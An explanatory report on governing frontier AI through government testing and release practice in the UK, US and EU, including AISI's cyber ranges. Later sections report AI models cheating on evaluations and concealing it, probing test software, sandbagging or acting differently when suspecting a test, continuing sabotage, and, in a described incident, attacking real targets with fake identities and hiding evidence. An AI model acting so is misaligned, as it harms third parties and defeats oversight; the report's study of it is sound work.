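# Regulating frontier AI through evaluation and deployment practice without new legislation

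## What evaluations, release decisions and statutes each do

Practice-based governance means steering AI developers through repeated testing, publication, requests and purchasing, without a statute written for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI of its time. The governments of the United Kingdom and the United States have worked this way since 2023. They test new models by agreement with the companies that build them, then use the results, their leverage as customers and some older legal powers to influence which models are released, when and to whom. In 2026 the US government used such means to stage one release and reverse another.

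Evaluations provide evidence about a model, but someone still has to decide whether to release it. Unless a law or contract requires otherwise, the developer is free to ignore a bad result.

### Frontier models and the ways they reach users

Frontier models are a kind of foundation model, which a developer trains on a very broad body of data and others can then adapt to many tasks, from writing software to answering medical questions. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, such as the ability to guide a non-expert through making a biological weapon. They chose "could" because many precautions have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. They also conceded that their definition is too loose for a regulator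 to apply. Legislators have mostly used the number of arithmetic operations that went into training instead, because a developer can count them. US state laws set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and the European Union sets it at 10²⁵.

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Many developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access through a chatbot or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Because every request passes through the developer's system, the developer can filter and log requests, close a customer's account, or switch the model off for everyone. Other developers publish the weights for download. Anyone with enough hardware can then run a copy and remove its safeguards, the measures meant to stop harmful uses, and nobody can recall the copies. A government can therefore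 still get a hosted model withdrawn after release, but it has to act before release if it wants to keep downloadable weights out of circulation.

A developer can also use a model heavily without releasing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes developers that run their most capable systems inside the company, sometimes in "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, or with access to the company's own code. Customers, journalists and outside researchers see none of this. Holding a model back from the public therefore removes only some of its risks.

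The developer makes the initial decision to release, limit or withdraw a model. It can give the model to a small approved group, add safeguards, or keep it in-house. Few public bodies have legal power over that choice. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. No US federal agency has a comparable power written for AI. The federal government used export controls when it wanted to cut off access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS finds no such provision in the newer bills in California, Illinois,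 Michigan or New York.

### Four kinds of evaluation

An evaluation is a structured test of a model, and the word covers four rather different exercises.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do at its best, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a piece of software. Testers often want the safeguards off, because a refusal would hide the ability they are trying to measure. The result also depends on how much computing power the testers let the model spend on each problem, so a low score on a small computing budget is weak evidence of safety. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that since OpenAI's o1 model of 2024, the same model reliably does better on many tasks when it has longer to work.

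A behaviour evaluation tests whether a model tends to deceive its users, go beyond its instructions or work around the people overseeing it. Anderljung and colleagues call this controllability and want every risk assessment to cover it alongside dangerous capabilities. A very capable model may behave better than a weaker one.

Safeguard evaluations test the protections around the model as users will encounter it. Testers act as attackers and look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting the model to do what its safeguards should block. The most serious finding is a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of harmful requests. Even good safeguards don't help if someone steals the model's weights or if employees use a version without the safeguards.

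Comparative evaluations put several models through the same tests. They show whether a new model adds to what people can already get elsewhere, or how far one country's developers trail another's. This matters for release decisions because withholding a model does little for safety if an equally capable one is free to download. California's law also makes a comparison when it defines catastrophic risk. It excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer cannot excuse its model by pointing to a rival's.

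Anderljung and colleagues proposed that test results should determine whether and how a developer deploys a model, with options ranging from unrestricted release to no release. They also proposed reassessing the model when new information about its capabilities emerges. Developers would have to agree to act on the results or be compelled to do so in some way.

### What a statute supplies

A regulatory statute usually supplies a defined duty, a named authority, a standard, a procedure, a penalty and an appeal, which evaluation and deployment practice lacks. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, includes most of these. AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, has the full text in its entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

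The law places the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. By the time they deploy a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played in them. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and only the Attorney General can sue. The law's standard for catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation,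 and the state can collect it only through a civil action, so a developer can contest the case in court before paying.

The EU AI Act sets out the right to be heard and the right to appeal more explicitly. Under Article 101, the European Commission must send a provider its preliminary findings and hear its answer before imposing a fine, which the Court of Justice may then cancel, reduce or increase. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider denies it access to a model for evaluation or fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93. In the US, no frontier AI statute imposes a fine on a developer that refuses an official's request to delay a model.

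California's SB 53 still leaves the developer to decide whether and when to release a model. It names no capability at which a developer must hold a model back. The developer sets its own thresholds, and the state can penalise it for departing from them. The law does not require officials to test the model, and it does not let California postpone a launch. Giving a model to someone mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a government institute can examine a model for weeks before the developer has to publish a report on it. Kwon and Casper add that the state gets summaries of risks from internal use, without the underlying data or any independent means of checking them.

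The European Commission has much stronger powers, but it too prefers to start with dialogue, so its day-to-day practice may look much like British or American practice. Its guidance page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, calls "technical compliance dialogues" a first tool of choice and reserves the formal powers for cases in which dialogue falls short.

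Legislators must also decide in advance whom a statute covers, a weakness that practice avoids. Ball and Ramakrishnan use the vetoed SB 1047 to show how quickly a legal threshold can fail. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Around the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which was strong largely because it spent time working on each question. It also released o1-mini, a far smaller model that beat many frontier models at coding and that the bill would almost certainly not have covered. Even counting the operations is contentious, since someone has to decide whether to include failed training runs or the computation used to generate artificial training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies, selected by a measure such as annual spending on AI research.

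SB 53 depends less on a fixed compute threshold because it includes a revenue test and a yearly review of its definitions. The EU rule in *Article 51* treats 10²⁵ operations only as a presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below that line. An official who works by request needs no threshold and can ask about any model, but developers cannot know beforehand whether a request will come or what would satisfy it.

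### The statutes that exist

The EU AI Act, a broad 2024 law, has bound providers of the most advanced general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. Three US states have enacted frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the act adopts California's thresholds but allows only 72 hours to report an incident, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, it is the first state to require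 annual independent audits of a developer's safety practices, starting in 2028.

Congress has passed no comparable law. In *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, the lawyer Jonathan Tam describes a federal preference for voluntary, industry-led safeguards, with several bills pending. The federal campaign against the state laws has also proceeded without a statute. Its main instruments are an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

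"Without new legislation" has a narrow meaning here. The UK government and the US federal government act without a frontier AI statute of their own, but the developers they deal with already have duties to California and, for their European business, to the European Commission.

### What practice-based governance is not

Company self-regulation looks like governance by practice from the outside, but the developer writes the rules, applies them and judges its own compliance. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is an example, although Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that the company designed it to fit the three state laws. Governance by practice requires a government to act by testing, making requests, publishing or buying. The distinction can be unclear, because a developer that gives its model to a state institute may be following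 its own policy.

Technical standards are written specifications for tasks such as running a test or protecting model weights. They apply to any company that adopts them and are not specific to one model. They bind a company only when a contract, a law or a regulator refers to them. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they approach national and international standards, but lets them choose which standards to use. The EU gives more weight to its Code of Practice. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act.

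The use of old statutes for new purposes is harder to classify. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into the social network X over its Grok AI tool, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform. The Commission acted under the Digital Services Act, a law about online platforms. Such an investigation has an authority, a procedure and a penalty, so it is more than practice. Yet the legislators who passed the law had not settled how it should apply to frontier models. The American use of export controls in June 2026 is hard to classify for a similar reason, since the power comes from a statute but the executive chose to apply it to an AI model.

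### From the first commitments to the end of the Biden order

The practice began in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments to the White House that included internal and external security testing before release. In October President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Days later the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit. Around the same time, the British and American governments each announced an AI Safety Institute, the first state bodies set up to test frontier models.

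At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. CSIS counts 20 signatories and ranks the text among the lightest of the nine frameworks it compares, probably because the firms helped negotiate it. The commitments still influenced California's SB 53, passed a year later. Legislators wrote in its findings that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, that their reporting was uneven, and that a mandate was therefore necessary. According to CSIS, a duty to hire outside evaluators was added to the California bill in July 2025 but removed before the final text, and New York removed a similar clause.

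A president can revoke an executive order at will, and Donald Trump revoked Biden's on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the compulsory reporting it had imposed. The British and American institutes continued to test models under voluntary agreements with developers. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year.

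## The UK AI Security Institute: testing by agreement and publishing the results

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests frontier models, often before their release, and has a larger budget than its American counterpart, CAISI. It has no legal power over developers, so it cannot compel them to grant access to a model, and it cannot block or delay a release. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains that AISI does not approve or ban models. It passes its findings to the developers, who can then strengthen their safeguards.

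The government made the institute's remit more specific when it renamed it in February 2025. In its announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the department listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the risks AISI would study, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. AISI also studies whether models stay within their instructions, which has proved important for the tests themselves.

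### Access by agreement

AISI gets early access to models under voluntary agreements with the main developers. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. According to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*, he also said ministers would consider legislation if the voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public. That possibility gives developers some reason beyond goodwill to cooperate, though they are not required to.

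A month later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had tested them. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* attributes that report to two anonymous people, one of them a senior administration official. In a letter published in September, AISI wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. On 12 October, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

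Accounts differ on how much access AISI had lost in between. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes a US block on all foreign testers, after which AISI resumed its work. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access, and Narayan spoke of working to "retain" it. He credited weeks of talks with the US government and the developers, including a gathering at Dumfries House in Scotland and meetings at the United Nations. Britain had no legal claim to access. Asked whether the access would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

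In November a House of Commons committee asked for a law. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists ten gaps that the committee found in British safeguards, including the lack of statutory powers to access models or halt an unsafe deployment. Developers had told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the companies apply different safety thresholds and each judges whether its own models meet them. The committee wants a new regulator that could require independent checks and delay or prohibit deployment, with AISI supplying technical evidence. Keeping the regulator separate from AISI might protect AISI's working relationships with developers, who may share less with a tester that can ban their products. A legal power to access models would still be of limited use in a case like September's, because American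 companies would have had to choose between the demands of two governments.

### From access to a published report

AISI described its methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which it wrote before it was renamed. Some details will have changed since, but the order of the steps is a useful guide to what happens once a developer agrees to a test.

AISI and the developer first agree on what AISI will get. AISI asks for the version the developer plans to release and a helpful-only version. It wants to be able to train the model further on particular tasks, and to turn the safeguards on and off so that it can test them separately from the model's abilities. It also asks for regular discussions with the developer's own testers and for their test results, so that it can check its findings against theirs.

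AISI and the developer both have secrets to protect. AISI seeks guarantees that the developer will not log its tests, since a developer that knew the questions could prepare a model for them. The developer is sharing an unreleased product, so AISI gives each company and exercise a code name and limits the details to named staff.

The model AISI can examine may differ from the one the public gets. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model, similar enough to the final one for the results to apply to both, but it conceded that nobody had precisely defined "similar enough".

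AISI tries to finish designing a test before the model arrives. Its staff write down the method, the scoring rules and the kind of headline claim they expect to make, and they draft the report. Researchers call this preregistration. It saves time when a release is close and makes it harder to choose a flattering or alarming analysis after seeing the results. Staff leave the final prompts and software settings undecided because they have to adapt them to each model.

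Testing can have up to three tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If they turn up something worrying, AISI staff spend another week or two manually trying to draw out abilities that the automated tests missed. The most intensive tier takes several weeks. It includes sustained attacks by outside experts and can include "uplift" studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search. This saves effort, but AISI may never run the thorough tests on a dangerous model that looks harmless in the quick ones. AISI listed such false negatives among its open problems.

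AISI then reports to the developer, ideally early enough to change a safeguard before release. It later publishes some of its results, but has never offered them as a certificate of safety. AISI thought the science was too young for anyone to give confident assurances that a particular system is safe, so a developer cannot fairly present an AISI test as government approval.

### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

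AISI's cyber tests show how this works in practice. The simpler ones are "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Until April 2025, no model could complete any of the expert-level exercises. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them, as AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

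These exercises test one skill at a time, but a real attacker has to chain many steps across several machines. AISI therefore built simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. The first, The Last Ones, has 32 steps from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI counts the steps each model completes, so it can track progress even among models that never finish. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

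Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so a higher one would probably have produced more successes. The network was also easier to attack than many real ones, because it had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

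The model version made a large difference. In May, AISI tested a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had finished, in 3 of 10.

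| Model | Range | Attempts that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

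Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the GPT-5.5 result. Ten attempts are too few to rank models precisely. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could be from about 7% to 65% at 95% confidence, and if it succeeds in 6, the range is about 26% to 88%.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with three separate groups of accounts and machines for the corporate, management and research sides of the business. The defences include automated protection on individual computers and a dedicated workstation for administrators. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy contains no route that AISI planted for the attacker to find.

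The models started with a network connection but no login details. They were told only to recover the stored form of the chief administrator's password in the research division, which would give them control of the division's Windows computers. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

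On 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* notes that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours, the figure used in headlines, and cost about $50. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the models forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

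Several conditions made the task easier. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the result does not show what a member of the public can get from them. No human or AI security team was watching the network. One of the Windows protections was off because it did not work well inside the simulation, and the software lacked recent patches. AISI also misconfigured a router, which let the models pose as machines already inside the network and reach internal services they should have had to break into first. The test therefore began closer to the goal than AISI intended.

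AISI thinks that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could each improve the models' results. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes its advice to read the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for the network AISI built, but the models might do worse against a network with defenders on duty.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

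OpenAI sorts its models by how dangerous their cyber abilities could be, and "Critical" ranks above "High". A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, then still unreleased. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High.

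AISI considers that Zero Energy supports the Critical rating for both Astra models. The case for the second route to that rating is good because the models had only a goal, the network was hardened, and they invented techniques that nobody had planted for them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had placed one level lower, failed every time. The router error weakens the match with "from start to finish", since the models skipped part of the break-in. A single simulated network cannot show that the models qualify by the first route, which concerns many real systems.

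In September another evaluator, the security company Irregular, had reached a more cautious conclusion. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, but records no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. Both results can be right, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning, and Zero Energy lacked a Windows protection and had a faulty router. A rating that depends on that word leaves a lot to the developer's judgement. AISI's evidence limits that judgement, but AISI has no say in the rating.

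### What a clean result proves

The Astra models' success proves that they could do the task. A failure to find something is much harder to interpret. AISI looked for models that sabotage safety research without being prompted to, and found no examples among those it tested. How reassuring that is depends first on the number of trials.

Suppose that a model fails a safety test with some fixed probability *p* on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

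(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If a model completes 100 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3%. At a 3% rate, a model that received a million requests of the tested kind would fail on about 30,000 of them. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

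Some models do misbehave in a few per cent of trials. AISI also ran tests that placed models partway through an act of sabotage to see whether they would continue it. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 4% and Claude Opus 4.6 3%. Claude Opus 4.7 never did. A model with a true rate of 3% would get through 100 trials without a failure about one time in 20, and its result would then match that of a model that never misbehaves.

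Automated tests are cheap to repeat many times. Even 300 runs of Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would total only about $50,000. But expert attacks on a model take so much human effort that AISI usually tries each scenario once, and a single attempt that finds no failure is consistent with almost any failure rate.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. A hundred variations on one question give less information than a hundred different questions, and more trials won't help if the model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test.

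### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model with this ability can make test results unreliable by deliberately underperforming on a capability test (sandbagging) or by behaving better during a test than it would elsewhere.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. This does not prove that Mythos 5.2 changed its behaviour, because a model can voice a suspicion without acting on it. But almost all the evidence comes from cases in which the model thought it might be under observation.

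The rule of three shows roughly how much this could weaken the evidence. If a model suspects a test in 96 of 100 clean trials, and good behaviour under suspicion counts as no evidence, only 4 trials remain and the true failure rate could be above 50%. That is the worst case, because good behaviour under suspicion is probably some evidence, though nobody can yet say how much.

Experimental evidence indicates that a model's suspicion that it is being tested can change its behaviour. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an outside evaluator of AI models, summarised this evidence in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025). Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being in a test and decreased when they added awareness. Hobbhahn put the rate of awareness at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models. Judging by these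 figures and AISI's 96%, the problem appears to have grown quickly, but AISI's figure comes from different tests, so they do not form a single trend line.

Suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested requires access to its internal workings. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need this access because a model may suspect a test without writing that down. With it, they can adjust the model's internal activity during a test, as testers did with Mythos Preview. AISI would have to request this access from developers too, and it is more sensitive than the ability to send prompts.

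Reading a model's written reasoning takes fewer resources, but it is becoming less reliable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used AISI's pre-deployment tests to track the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving AI agent. They found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Bad behaviour during a test is still informative, as an accident at AISI showed. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cyber evaluation. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had access to the open internet, with some safety filters disabled, and they took sustained action against real people and organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on. Eastern Eye reports that the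 model created fake identities to persuade people to approve its actions and rewrote files to hide the evidence.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used simulated copies of the original exercise to test whether Mythos 5 acted this way because it believed it was playing a game. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other developers' models. They recommend that evaluators count harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model's suspicion that it is being tested therefore weakens evidence of good behaviour much more than evidence of harmful behaviour.

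### Cheating

Models can also cheat on capability tests, which can make them look more able than they are. AISI ran five leading models through 475 test runs each and found that all five cheated, by breaking a rule or taking a shortcut outside the task. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that models looked up answers online, worked around network restrictions and probed the software running the test. In one unsolvable exercise that AISI had set up wrongly, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

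More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI attributes the differences in cheating rates to how developers trained the models. When testers asked, models admitted the cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI uses manual review and a second AI model to detect cheating. It treats the rates it finds as minimums because its monitor can miss cases.

AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, so the Astra models could not look up a solution or attack anyone outside. The faulty router still gave them an unintended shortcut. Future versions will have stronger network isolation, with one starting point outside the company's network and another inside it.

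The July accident had already forced AISI to change its methods. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reviewed the design of its tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), which AISI published on 1 October, announced that most testing could resume. The pause overlapped with the September dispute over access, so the American request was not the only reason British testing slowed that autumn. Tighter controls also have a drawback, because real attackers have the internet and a test without it may understate what they could do with the same model.

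### Whether findings change safeguards or releases

The government says AISI's work makes models safer before the public gets them. In a December 2025 press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan said that officials work with developers to find vulnerabilities and fix them before wide use. The release reports that AISI's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of a model and several hours in the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

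This is weak evidence of AISI's influence. The 40-fold figure shows that the safeguards got better, but developers had their own reasons to improve them and their own staff working on it. The release gives no example in which AISI found a flaw, the developer made a change and a second test showed the result. It also comes from the department that runs and funds AISI.

Developers give some support to the claim. OpenAI attributes part of GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks to internal and external testing followed by repairs, and it retests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. An AISI finding could plausibly lead to a lasting change in this way. But OpenAI does not separate the outside testers' work from its own, so a reader cannot tell how much each contributed.

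The evidence that AISI has changed a release decision is weaker still. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, before AISI published its evaluation, and the limits on its release were the company's own. Both Astra models were already available to the public, with safeguards, when AISI reported on Zero Energy. AISI also took part in testing Anthropic's Fable 5, but it was the US government that got that model withdrawn. AISI may have some influence that the public can't see, because if it reports a flaw privately and the developer fixes it before launch, neither has to disclose it.

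The effect on network defenders is much easier to document. The NCSC published advice alongside the Zero Energy results. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, cautioned that the results did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. He told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to patch flaws within hours. He also expected models with downloadable weights to reach a similar level during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that they trail the frontier by four to six months. No agreement with OpenAI could prevent that, but the warning gives network owners some time to prepare.

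## The US testing centre: agreements with developers and the halt to public reports

CAISI does much of the same work for the US government as AISI does for the British government, but it publishes far less about American models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the Biden-era AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025. By autumn 2026 the administration had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using President Trump's preferred term for AI.

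The centre now has an openly national purpose. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It compares American models with those of adversaries and looks for backdoors in foreign systems. It also represents US interests against foreign regulation that the government considers burdensome. That last task gives the centre some stake in how American models compare with Chinese ones, so its comparisons need checking against those made by others.

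### What the agreements provide

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The agreements let CAISI test models before public release, assess them again afterwards and do research with the developers, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, the administration's 2025 strategy. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies these as the August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST did not say which terms had changed.

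Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies may take part in the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes. NIST's expertise is in measurement, so it needs people who know, for example, which steps in making a weapon are hard. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where evaluators can presumably use secret material that they could not load onto a company's servers.

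By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST's announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements" and does not commit developers to wait for the results or act on them.

It is hard to establish how many improvements followed. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found fewer, or it may have reported them privately. Transformer does not blame the staff, whom it ranks among the strongest technical talent in Washington. They include CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models.

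CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer puts AISI's budget at almost six times CAISI's and adds that AISI has more than three times the staff.

### Chinese models, tested without an agreement

Most of what the public knows about CAISI's findings comes from its reports on Chinese models. CAISI can test these models without an agreement because DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai publish the weights. It can download a model, run it on servers it controls and publish the results. The AI Action Plan directs it to do this.

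CAISI released its first such report on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other agencies. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more.

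DeepSeek's models did even worse on security. CAISI tested for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads while it works, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In the simulated tests, some of the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails or ran malware. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

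Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates", and he called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was more careful, describing the results as preliminary and the measurements as having known methodological limitations, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. CAISI also said it was not claiming that any model was superior, on a specific task or in general.

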